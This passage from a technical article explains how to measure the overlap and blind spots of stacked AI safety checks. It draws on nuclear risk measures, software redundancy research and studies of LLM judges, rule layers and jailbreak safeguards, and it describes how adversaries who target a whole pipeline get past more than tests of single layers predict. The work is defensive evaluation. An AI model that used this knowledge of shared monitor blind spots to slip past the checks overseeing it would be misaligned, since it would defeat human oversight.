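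A pairwise interaction term separates the two cases. For B and C it is:

I(B, C) = v(B and C) − v(B) − v(C) + v(neither)

A negative term means the layers overlap, and a positive term means they depend on each other. With A off, the term for B and C is 840 − 750 − 790 + 0 = −700, which reflects the 700 harmful inputs that both flag. With A on, it is 900 − 860 − 890 + 450 = −400, because A already stops 300 of those inputs. The corresponding terms in the full pipeline are −40 for A and B and −50 for A and C, so B and C overlap far more with each other there than either does with A.

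The operator would lose those 400 catches only by removing both B and C, so the term accounts for catches that neither leave-one-out result includes.

In the rearranged pipeline, the term for B and C becomes +400 if the cases sent to C pass when C is off. B stops nothing without C to judge its cases, and C receives no cases without B. B and C each still have a Shapley share of 200 in the 400 inputs that both flag and A misses, but removing either one now lets all 400 through.

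Published results can provide the same information if they cover all four combinations of two layers. In Meta's replay test of LlamaFirewall, PromptGuard and AlignmentCheck together lowered attack success by about 9 percentage points less than the sum of their separate reductions, so their interaction term is about −9 points. The Shapley values are 5.6 points for PromptGuard and 10.2 for AlignmentCheck.

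### Importance measures from nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have long had to rank safety equipment with overlapping functions. A reactor has several backups for most safety functions, so serious damage usually requires a combination of failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, uses the term "minimal cutset" for the smallest combination that would cause a given accident.

Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981), in *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*, a report for the NRC, found that an engineering measure due to Barlow and Proschan equals the Shapley value if components are equally likely to fail in any order and none are repaired. The measure is the probability that a particular component's failure is the one that brings the system down.

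B's 330 credits are the average number of inputs that start to leak when B breaks, if the three checks in the original pipeline break one after another in random order. An input that several checks flag starts to leak when the last of them breaks. The corresponding averages are 205 for A and 365 for C. The Shapley value therefore describes what happens as the whole pipeline breaks down, whereas an operator thinking of dropping B needs to know what happens if only B is removed.

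When components can be repaired, a component's share of breakdowns can differ from its Shapley value. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip describe a three-component system in which the third component's Shapley value is two thirds. That component causes only about half of the system's breakdowns if failures are rare and repairs quick, but nearly all of them if components are out of service most of the time.

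Four other measures are common in nuclear risk analysis. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) introduced two of them, risk achievement worth and risk reduction worth. Risk achievement worth ranks features by how important their maintenance is to keeping risk at its present level, and risk reduction worth ranks them by how much improving them would reduce risk. *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application* (Vesely and Davis, 1985) covers human actions as well as design features, so the approach extends to human reviewers.

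For the invented pipeline, the risk is the number of leaks, currently 100, and a layer "fails" when it misses a harmful input. The measures compare the present pipeline with one in which a given layer misses everything or misses nothing:

| Measure | Calculation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Birnbaum | Leaks if the layer misses everything, minus leaks if it misses nothing | 160 | 110 | 140 |
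| Risk achievement worth | Leaks if the layer misses everything, divided by current leaks | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Fussell-Vesely | Share of current leaks that would stop if the layer missed nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk reduction worth | Current leaks, divided by leaks if the layer missed nothing | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Risk achievement worth is the leave-one-out result expressed as a ratio. B's score is 1.1 because losing its 10 unique catches would raise leaks from 100 to 110. If the pipeline leaked only 10 inputs with B in place, the same 10 catches would give B a score of 2.

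The operator has to calculate the ratio by setting B's verdicts to "miss" on every input, not by measuring the leak rate among the inputs B actually missed. B missed 250 harmful inputs, of which 100 leaked. That 40% leak rate is four times the overall rate, so the second method would give a score of 4. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip prove that the two calculations agree in general only if components fail independently. Inputs that B misses are unusually hard for C as well, so their leak rate is a poor guide to how many of the inputs B catches would leak without B.

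An input leaks only if A, B and C all miss it, so making any one check perfect would stop every leak. Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) is therefore 1 for all three. *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* (Laitonen and Niemelä, 2014) gives risk reduction worth as 1/(1 − FV), which is unbounded when FV is 1. Since each measure is the same for all three checks, neither can rank them.

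Both become useful when harm can arrive by several paths that different layers guard. Suppose the operator extends the pipeline to images and tool results. The 1,000 harmful text inputs still face all three checks, and 100 leak. Only C can read images, and it misses 80 of 300 harmful ones. Only A examines tool results, and it misses 20 of 50 harmful ones. There are now 200 leaks, and the measures differ:

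| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Birnbaum | 210 | 110 | 440 |
| Risk achievement worth | 1.45 | 1.05 | 2.3 |
| Fussell-Vesely | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Risk reduction worth | 2.5 | 2 | 10 |

A perfect B would stop the 100 text leaks, half the total, but none of the leaks through images or tool results. Removing B would add only 10 leaks, or 5%. B therefore contributes little now, though a much better classifier in its place could contribute a lot. C scores highest on every measure because no other layer covers images.

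Regulators have found it hard to turn such scores into decisions. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 2000) describes one rule in use, which counted equipment as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeded 0.1, if its risk achievement worth exceeded 100, or if the first exceeded 0.005 and the second exceeded 2. Other applications used different thresholds, and the committee noted that nobody knew how these choices related to the actual risk of an accident. Every check in both versions of the pipeline would count as highly significant under the rule described here.

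The committee also warned that a group of components can be significant even when none of its members is. B and C have risk achievement worths of only 1.1 and 1.4 in the original pipeline, but removing both would raise leaks from 100 to 550, giving the pair a score of 5.5. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards preferred to calculate how each option would change the risk, and saw importance measures as a substitute when that is difficult. For a pipeline that blocks on any flag, replaying complete verdicts makes this calculation easy.

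## When layers miss the same cases

Multiplying the miss rates of stacked safety checks, the usual argument for stacking them, is valid only if the checks fail independently. This means that the second check is no more likely to miss a case the first one missed than any other harmful case. If two independent checks each miss 10% of harmful cases, only 1% should get past both.

In the original invented pipeline, where any flag leads to a block, A misses 55% of the harmful inputs, B misses 25% and C misses 21%. Multiplying the three rates gives 2.9%, or 29 leaks per 1,000 harmful inputs, but the pipeline leaks 100. An operator who tested each check separately and multiplied the miss rates would expect less than a third of the real leaks, even though each rate is accurate.

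Most of the error comes from the overlap between B's and C's misses. C misses 160 (64%) of the 250 harmful inputs that B misses, compared with 21% of harmful inputs overall. If the operator starts from the measured 160 and multiplies only by A's miss rate, the estimate rises from 29 leaks to 88. The remaining 12 leaks arise because the inputs that B and C both miss are also slightly harder than average for A.

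Overlapping misses reduce what a second check adds but don't make it useless. C catches 90 of the 250 inputs that B misses. If their misses were independent, it would catch about 198.

### Measuring the overlap

The correlation φ (phi) measures how far two checks depart from independence. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no outcomes, here whether each check misses a case. It is zero if the misses are independent, positive if the checks tend to miss the same cases, and negative if they tend to miss different ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the identity that links φ to the joint miss rate of two checks with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

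joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the multiplication estimate, and the second corrects it. For B and C, the first term is 5.25% and the measured joint miss rate is 16%, which gives a φ of 0.61.

Comparing φ across pairs of checks can mislead, because φ can reach 1 only when both checks in a pair have the same miss rate. A misses far more than B, so their φ could not exceed 0.52 even if A missed every input that B missed.

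In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang proposes a measure that is easier to interpret, the number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. The result is the number of independent layers, each missing a share g of cases, that would produce the measured joint miss rate. For B and C, g is the square root of 0.25 × 0.21, or about 0.229. If two layers with that miss rate were independent, 5.25% of harmful inputs would get past both. The measured share that gets past both B and C is 16%, which is equivalent to 1.24 independent layers.

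| Pair | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses | φ | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A and B | 137.5 | 140 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.40 |
| A and C | 115.5 | 110 | −0.03 | 2.05 | 1.45 |
| B and C | 52.5 | 160 | 0.61 | 1.24 | 1.06 |

The floor is the score a pair would have if the weaker check missed every input that the better one missed. It equals 1 when the two miss rates are the same and rises as they move apart. A and B overlap less than B and C, since their score of 1.98 is almost 2, the value for two independent checks, while the 1.24 for B and C is near that pair's floor. But the gap between the two scores overstates the difference, because A and B could not score below 1.40 however much they overlapped. A and C score slightly above 2 because they miss fewer of the same inputs than two independent checks would.

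The measure excludes the layers' accuracy by design, so it cannot rank whole pipelines. A and C count as 2.05 layers. Adding B lowers the count to 1.95, although leaks fall from 110 to 100. The count drops because B is more accurate than the average of A and C, which raises the standard for comparison, and because B overlaps heavily with C. An operator can use the count to find pairs that overlap, but should choose between pipelines by their joint miss rates.

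An operator cannot calculate those rates from catch counts under any credit rule. Overlap also complicates capture-recapture, which estimates how many cases no check caught.

### Why separately built checks fail together

Software engineers faced the same problem when they wanted very reliable programs for aircraft and nuclear plants. Some proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions on each input, and taking the majority answer. They expected the teams to make unrelated mistakes.

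Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that expectation usually fails. For each input, let θ be the share of all the programs that programmers might have written for the task that would get this input wrong. If an engineer picks two of those programs at random, both fail on the input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

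joint failure rate = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is again the multiplication estimate. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so any variation in difficulty makes programs fail together more often than multiplication predicts. This happens even if the programmers never talked to each other and used different methods.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. But because both coins are always under the same condition, they land tails together 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

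The effect is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated in a few inputs. Eckhardt and Lee made up a distribution in which about 99% of inputs cause no failures in any program, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. The average failure rate is about 2 in 10,000. Multiplying the two programs' failure rates predicts that they will fail together about 4 times in 100 million, but the formula gives 6 times in a million, roughly 145 times as often. They calculated that majority voting would need 17 versions to get below one failure in a billion, instead of the five that independence predicts.

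Difficulty alone could explain the overlap between B and C, without any shared flaw in how the checks work. Suppose 200 of the harmful inputs are subtle and 800 are obvious. B misses 180 of the subtle inputs and 70 of the obvious ones, while C misses 175 and 35. If the two checks failed independently within each group, they would both miss about 158 subtle inputs and 3 obvious ones, for a total of 161, almost exactly the 160 in the example.

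The formula changes if the two checks are of different kinds, a case that Littlewood and Miller modelled in 1989, as Yang notes. An input may be hard for one kind and easy for the other, so each kind has its own θ, and the covariance between the two replaces the variance. The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both kinds, zero if their difficulties are unrelated, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. A set of rules looks for particular text, and the presence of that text may have little to do with how subtle a request seems to a language model. This is one way A could be close to independent of B and C.

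Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not filter out faults the versions shared.

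Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a version they had tested extensively. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if failures were independent, and some inputs caused eight versions to fail. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar, which fits the explanation based on difficulty.

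One short program written by students shows that building components separately is not enough to make their failures independent, but it is too little evidence to estimate how often AI safety checks will fail together.

### Rules and LLM judges

Yang's study, published in October 2026, tests whether checks on AI agents miss cases independently. It uses 1,119 proposed actions, such as shell commands and network requests, each labelled by whether a safe system should allow it, warn about it or block it. The miss rates come from the 560 actions labelled for blocking. The checks are four LLM judges, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, and a layer of 174 text-matching rules. The judges saw each action but not the accompanying description, which sometimes named the threat.

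Yang also built the rule layer. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) introduced the software it comes from and 930 of the 1,119 test actions. The developers used 300 of these to tune the rules. The other 630 came later, but when one exposed a gap, the developers added a rule and kept the case in the set. On most of the data, the rules therefore had an advantage that the judges lacked. Yang discloses this in both papers and has published each layer's verdict on every action, so others can recalculate the overlap.

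The rules missed 13.4% of the actions that a safe system should block, and the Claude Opus judge missed 10.5%. Multiplying these rates gives an expected joint miss rate of 1.4%, and the actual rate was 1.3% (7 of 560). The Claude Haiku judge also missed 10.5%. The expected joint miss rate for Haiku and Opus was therefore 1.1%, but the actual rate was 5.2% (29 of 560). Together, the two judges let through about four times as many dangerous actions as the rules and Opus did, even though the individual miss rates were similar.

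The same difference appeared across the other pairs. The following figures count a referral to a human as a miss:

| Stack | Equivalent layers | Floor | Joint misses of 560 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two judges (6 pairs) | 1.22–1.44 | 1.02–1.17 | 27–53 |
| Four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 | 19 |
| Rules and one judge (4 pairs) | 1.86–2.09 | 1.01–1.09 | 7–14 |
| Rules and four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 | 2 |

The rules combined with any one judge missed fewer dangerous actions than all four judges together. The figure for the full stack is very uncertain because it depends on only two joint misses.

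Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang added a DeepSeek judge on two of the three sets of actions, where it and OpenAI's judge together counted as 1.26 layers, and it and the rules counted as 1.83. Models from different companies may find the same actions hard, but Yang could not determine how much of the overlap comes from difficulty. Yang measured the difficulty of each action by how many of the other layers missed it. Difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the excess joint misses, depending on which layers Yang included and how referrals counted. This measure of difficulty is crude because it relies on only a handful of layers, so the unexplained joint misses are not evidence of a shared flaw.

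The pattern of overlap changed less between models than the solo miss rates did. Claude Sonnet 5, used in the main run, missed 95 of the 560 actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 when Yang repeated the test. In both runs, the rules' misses overlapped little with the judges' misses, and the judges' misses overlapped with each other.

The repeat run also fixed the model version on every call, because in the main run Yang had asked for Opus 5 but Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field recording which model had replied. Opus 4.8 handled 79% of the dangerous actions in one set and 32% in another, so the change of model could have caused an apparent difference between the sets. Anyone measuring overlap between LLM judges should record which version answered each call.

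### What the study does not establish

Yang did not establish that the rules and judges fail independently. Finding no correlation may only mean the sample is too small to show one. Before repeating the judges' runs, Yang set a standard for independence, which required the whole 90% interval for the odds ratio to lie between 0.5 and 2. This ratio divides a judge's odds of missing an action that the rules missed by its odds of missing one that the rules caught, so a value of 1 means independence.

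None of the four pairs met that standard once Yang adjusted for testing four of them. For the rules and OpenAI's judge, with referrals counted as catches, the interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02, so the two checks could tend to miss different actions or strongly tend to miss the same ones. All four pairs met a looser standard, but Yang rejected it because two judges that clearly overlapped also met it.

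Near-independence also helps little if a layer is weak. The remaining 189 test actions concern subjects such as cloud identities and software supply chains, which the default rules do not target. The rules missed 46 of the 87 dangerous actions in this set, or 52.9%, compared with about 6% in each of the other two sets. A rule layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what a judge misses, even if the two are perfectly independent. Rules plus a judge beat two judges in all 12 comparisons on the 630-action set, but in only one of 12 on the 189 actions.

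The 189 actions come from the same project as the rules, though someone outside it checked the labels. Yang therefore also ran the rules and the three Anthropic judges on dangerous shell scripts collected by another research team. Of the 558 scripts that every layer judged, the rules missed 431 and each judge missed between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 is the floor and 1 is full independence, pairing the rules with a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own data. Pairs of judges still overlapped more, scoring 0.11 to 0.19. The evidence is therefore fairly consistent that rules overlap less with judges than judges do with each other, but the evidence that rules and judges are close to independent comes mainly from cases that the rules' developer collected.

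Nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks either. An attacker who knew the rules could look for actions that both the rules and the judges miss. The average overlap on a fixed set is a poor predictor of how often the attacker would succeed.

### A more accurate layer that adds nothing

One of Yang's tests shows how a layer can do better alone without improving the pipeline. An extra pack of rules for cloud services lowered the rule layer's solo miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, with referrals counted as misses. Yang then added the rule layer to each of the four possible groups of three judges and counted the actions it caught that the judges had missed. The total across the four groups was 86 both with and without the pack.

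The pack had caught more dangerous actions, but none that a group of three judges had missed. All four judges caught every action it caught on the 189-action set, and no group of three missed either of the two it caught elsewhere. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions when it ran alone, yet it added 9 catches across the four groups. A fourth judge in each group added 22.

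This result comes from one pack that caught fewer than 20 extra actions, so it does not mean that improving rules is always wasted effort. It does show that a layer can become more accurate and less independent at the same time, because developers often fix the easy cases first. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood examined a similar tradeoff in ordinary programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike.

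Suppose developers improve B in the invented pipeline so that it catches 50 more harmful inputs, which lowers its miss rate from 25% to 20%. If C already catches all 50, the pipeline still leaks 100 inputs, but if all 50 are among the current leaks, it leaks only 50. Developers can tell the two cases apart only by checking which inputs the improvement affects.

### When a referral counts as a catch

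OpenAI's judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human, while the rules and the other judges referred between 2 and 17 each. The five conclusions that Yang found to depend on the scoring of referrals are:

| Conclusion | Referrals count as catches | Referrals count as misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Solo miss rate of OpenAI's judge | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its φ with the other judges | 0.15–0.25 | at least 0.33 |
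| Catches it adds to the other three judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers when paired with another judge | 1.40–1.57 | 1.34–1.44 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge significantly beat two judges (630-action set) | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Yang calls these reversals, though some are only changes in size. The first matters most, because the judge that looked by far the best turns out to be ordinary.

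How to score a referral depends on what happens to it. If a human reviews it before the action runs and usually makes the right decision, counting it as a catch may be reasonable. Yang's study included no human reviewers, so it cannot show how often they would decide correctly. If nobody reads the referral and the software eventually lets the action run, it is a miss.

The lenient rule can even give credit to a broken layer. Yang's AgentTrust returns "review" whenever its LLM judge is unreachable. This is a sensible precaution, but an evaluator who counted every "review" as a catch would give an offline judge a perfect score on the cases sent to it.

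### Overlap when attackers adapt

In an August 2026 study, Alotaibi and Ahmed examined overlap using an adversary that adapts to each safeguard. They put seven safeguards around two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, and tested them with 100 harmful requests. The safeguards were two filters on the prompt text, a separate guard model that classifies prompts and responses, two probes that read the protected model's internal activations, an added system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that compares the model's responses to several altered copies of a prompt.

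They distinguish three quantities that researchers might all describe as overlap:

| What the testers compare | What the result measures |
|---|---|
| Which harmful requests succeed when the adversary attacks each safeguard separately | Whether the same requests are vulnerable behind both safeguards |
| What each safeguard does with exactly the same prompts | Whether both safeguards miss the same inputs |
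| What succeeds when the adversary attacks the assembled pipeline | How much gets through in use |

The identity for φ applies to the second quantity. Attacking each safeguard separately measures only the first, because a prompt that gets past one safeguard might not get past the other. Yang's study measured the second, since every layer checked the same actions.

For the first quantity, the correlation φ on Vicuna ranged from 0.488 to 0.646 among the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model. Correlations this high can arise without any safeguard, because some requests are easier to get the model to answer than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore ran the attack three times with no safeguard. The correlation between two of these runs averaged 0.620, with the three estimates ranging from 0.564 to 0.658. The most correlated pair of safeguards exceeded that average by only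 0.026 and fell within the range of the three estimates.

This means only that the experiment found no overlap beyond what the attack produced by itself, not that the safeguards are independent. When the researchers adjusted for how often each request had succeeded without safeguards, the average φ fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%. In a second statistical method, difficulty accounted for 83% of the correlation. On Llama-2, difficulty accounted for only 34% under the first method, and so few attacks succeeded there that the baseline was unreliable.

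For the second quantity, the researchers gave all seven safeguards the same 800 adversarial prompts. One text filter and one probe had a φ of exactly 1 because neither blocked anything: both passed on the model's own response to every prompt. The comparison also included the model with no safeguard, and its results matched theirs, which revealed the reason. Without it, the φ of 1 could have looked like a perfect shared blind spot.

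Blocking many prompts did not always help either. On Llama-2, the other probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its results still correlated with those of the unprotected model (φ = 0.965), because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

The third quantity was worse than the separate tests suggested. With the guard model removed, the other six safeguards all failed on 47.3% of requests when the adversary attacked them one at a time. When the adversary attacked the six together, 57.3% of attempts succeeded. All four pairs tested this way also let through more than the separate results implied. Adversaries who target a whole pipeline can do far better than tests of single layers suggest.

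Separate tests also underestimated how often ordinary users would have harmless requests refused. When the seven safeguards ran one at a time, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused because of at least one of them. The full pipeline refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had caused the model to refuse on its own. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, so they can affect each other's results.

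### How the best layer changed with the adversary

The guard model was clearly the strongest safeguard in the first set of attacks on Vicuna. Alotaibi and Ahmed then used a second adversary that searched in a different way, with about a thirtieth of the effort. Each adversary made 300 attempts against each arrangement:

| Safeguard in place | Successes, first adversary | Successes, second adversary |
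|---|---:|---:|
| None | 222 (74%) | 67 (22%) |
| Guard model | 9 (3%) | 58 (19%) |
| Added system prompt | 225 (75%) | 22 (7%) |

The second adversary succeeded much less often than the first against the unprotected model, but it got past the guard model more than six times as often. Relative to no safeguard, the guard model lowered the first adversary's success rate by 71 percentage points and the second's by only 3. The added system prompt had no measurable effect against the first adversary, but of all seven safeguards, it was the one the second adversary beat least often.

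These differences only roughly measure what each safeguard contributes, because the adversary searched again for each arrangement and the prompts differed. The models are also old and small, and each adversary used a single method. Still, the second adversary had higher success rates in all three repetitions, which is strong evidence that the guard model's 3% applied to one adversary and not to attacks in general.

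Results also depended on the protected model. On identical prompts, the safeguard that compares responses to altered copies lowered attack success on Vicuna but not on Llama-2. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend reporting the adversary and the protected model with any figure for overlap or strength. The added system prompt raised refusals of the 100 harmless requests from 8 to 39. An operator who had tested only the first adversary would have had good reason to remove that prompt, and would have lost the safeguard that worked best against the second.

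## Estimating what every layer missed

A pipeline's log doesn't distinguish leaks from harmless inputs that were let through. The original invented pipeline, which blocks any input that a check flags, lets through 98,900 harmless inputs and 100 harmful ones. For all 99,000, the log shows that three checks ran and none flagged anything. On a test set, the labels identify the leaks, but live traffic has no labels.

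### Labels from flagged cases only

Reviewers usually label only the inputs that the pipeline flagged. In the example they would find 900 harmful inputs among 2,000. An operator who divided each check's catches by those 900 would conclude that A catches 50% of harmful inputs, B 83%, C 88% and the whole pipeline 100%. The true rates are 45%, 75%, 79% and 90%.

The error is even larger for false alarm rates, and it goes in the other direction. B flags at least 850 (77%) of the 1,100 harmless inputs that the reviewers see, but less than 1% of all harmless inputs.

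Leaving leaks out of the count inflates all three catch rates by the same factor, so their order and ratios are still correct. The number of unique catches doesn't depend on leaks. An operator can therefore choose which check to drop without estimating the leaks, but needs an estimate to know whether the pipeline is safe enough.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an invented cancer screening programme in which most patients with an abnormal scan have a biopsy and few of the others do:

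| Scan | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Using only the patients who had a biopsy, the scan appears to catch 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, takes the share of cancers among the biopsies in each row and applies it to everyone in that row, which gives the last column. The scan's corrected catch rate is 67 out of 117, or 57%. In general:

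catch rate = F·h_F / (F·h_F + U·h_U)

F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases, and h_F and h_U are the shares of labelled cases in each group that are harmful.

The correction assumes that only the test result affects who gets a biopsy. If doctors also choose patients with worrying symptoms, the few biopsies in the second row will contain too many cancers. Labels taken from user complaints about an AI system have the same fault, because people complain about the inputs and outputs that look worst.

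*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes how to extend the method to three screening tests. With three checks, the operator can repeat the calculation for each of the eight combinations of verdicts. In the invented pipeline, reviewers have already labelled the inputs in seven of these combinations, so the operator needs a new sample only from the inputs that no check flagged.

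Researchers often overlook the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had unrecognised verification bias. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026), a paper on LLM judges in biomedicine, restricts when recall (the catch rate) can be reported. Errors that reviewers add to a detector's list count as its misses only after a documented and sufficiently complete search for misses.

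The correction also becomes unstable when the search finds few misses. If the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected catch rate would be 77%. With one, it would be 87%, and with none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected rate of 100% because it found no misses. One miss would have lowered the rate to 70%. The correction is also unstable for a good safety pipeline, because few of the inputs it passes are harmful.

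### Auditing what passed

The most direct remedy is to draw inputs at random from the traffic that passed and have someone label them. In the invented pipeline, 1,000 audited inputs contain one leak on average. Since the audit covers one input in 99, each leak it finds stands for 99:

| Leaks found in 1,000 inputs | Chance of this result | Estimated leaks | Estimated catch rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
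| 0 | 36% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 99 | 90% |
| 2 or more | 27% | 198 or more | 82% or less |

Even the most accurate result, finding one leak, is weak evidence, because the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 550 leaks in total, which corresponds to a catch rate anywhere from 62% to nearly 100%. At three minutes an input, the audit takes 50 hours. To find about 25 leaks, reviewers would have to read a quarter of everything that passed.

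An operator can run a proposed new layer on the leaks an audit finds to see whether it would have caught any. The estimated number of leaks, combined with the labels on blocked traffic, also gives the joint miss rate for each pair of checks. B and C both miss 60 inputs that A catches, so with 100 leaks there are 160 inputs that both miss.

### Sampling by risk score

Auditors can find more leaks by sampling risky-looking traffic more heavily, but they then have to correct their estimate for the uneven sampling. Suppose 80 of the 100 leaks are in the tenth of passed inputs with the highest risk scores, and the auditors label 500 inputs from that tenth and 500 from the rest. Each leak they find in the risky group counts as about 20 leaks in the estimate, because they read one input in 20 there, and each leak they find in the other group counts as about 178.

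This audit finds about four leaks on average instead of one. The estimate is still correct on average, and its standard error falls from 99 leaks to 71, about the same reduction as doubling the size of a random audit. Although the audit finds about four times as many leaks, the error doesn't fall further because each leak found in the low-risk group adds 178 to the estimate.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest runs every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Each item's chance of selection depends on its number of views multiplied by a risk score from the company's safety models. A small constant added to the score keeps low-scoring items in the draw, and items without a score receive a typical one. The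 estimate weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so the risk score affects which items are labelled but not what counts as a violation.

Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, samples drawn with this method contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples chosen by views alone. Dobi and colleagues also simulated sampling that followed the score more or less closely. Using the unmodified score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample heavily on the riskiest items, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the unmodified score. When they made the score less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average but became less precise.

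Reweighting cannot compensate for leaks that the sample happens to miss. In the example, 20 leaks have low scores, and 89% of audits would find none of them. A new kind of attack that every layer rates as harmless would probably be in this low-scoring group. Sampling also cannot cover conversations that the operator did not store, or reveal harm that reviewers cannot recognise by looking at one input at a time.

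Pinterest uses an LLM to label its samples, at about a twentieth of the cost of human review. The lower cost allows much larger samples, but labelling errors then become the main concern. If 0.1% of items are harmful and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless items, about half of the apparent violations are mistakes. The invented pipeline passed 99,000 inputs, of which 100, or about 0.1%, were leaks. A model that labelled all 99,000, correctly marked 90% of the leaks and wrongly marked 0.1% of the harmless inputs would report about 189 leaks.

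If the operator knows the labeller's recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, a correction by Rogan and Gladen recovers the true share:

true share = (measured share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

But measuring a false positive rate near 0.1% takes thousands of labelled harmless inputs. The labeller's recall must also hold for leaks, which are harder to detect than ordinary harmful inputs because every layer has already missed them. C catches 79% of all harmful inputs but only 36% of those that B misses. If the labeller resembles one of the layers, its recall could drop similarly. Dobi and colleagues have people check a random part of the daily sample so that the measured error rates apply to the traffic they are auditing.

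Counting what a classifier flags is a poor substitute for the audit. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) tested these counts as a way to estimate how common each class of content is, and the estimates were poor.

### Seeding known harmful cases

An operator can also insert known harmful inputs and count how many get through. If the invented pipeline received 200 such inputs and caught 180, the estimated catch rate would be 90%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 94%. This estimate is far more precise than the random audit's, and nobody has to search for leaks. It applies to real harmful inputs only if the inserted ones are equally hard to catch.

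Airports use seeding to measure how well X-ray screeners detect threats. Because real bombs are so rare that a screener may never see one, many airports use threat image projection, software that merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the image of a passenger's bag. It records whether the screener reports the threat and then gives feedback. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

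Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) examined whether the projected threats look real in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* The average hit rate at the European airport they studied was 88%. They asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of the airport's projected images. They deliberately included extra images that screeners had missed, and corrected the results for this. The raters judged 34% of the images unrealistic, because the threat was badly placed in the image or because no attacker would have hidden it there, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto bags.

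Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overestimates how often screeners would detect real threats. It is more useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on projected images also do well on a certification test. Seeding also changes the task, because people miss more targets when targets are rare, and one purpose of threat image projection is to make them more common. A high hit rate on seeded items may therefore not apply to a reviewer who receives no seeds and has stopped expecting anything harmful.

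Anthropic's study of paid testers was a seeded test of human review, since it planted dangerous commands. Other recent AI work seeds faults offline. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) gave a rule-based checker and two LLM judges the same recorded evidence for research claims, with 553 seeded faults. The checker detected all of them, while the judges detected 61.8% and 57.7%. None of the three raised a false alarm on 19 valid controls. The faults were variations on two papers and one piece of software, so the checker's perfect score is weak evidence of how well it would detect other kinds of faults.

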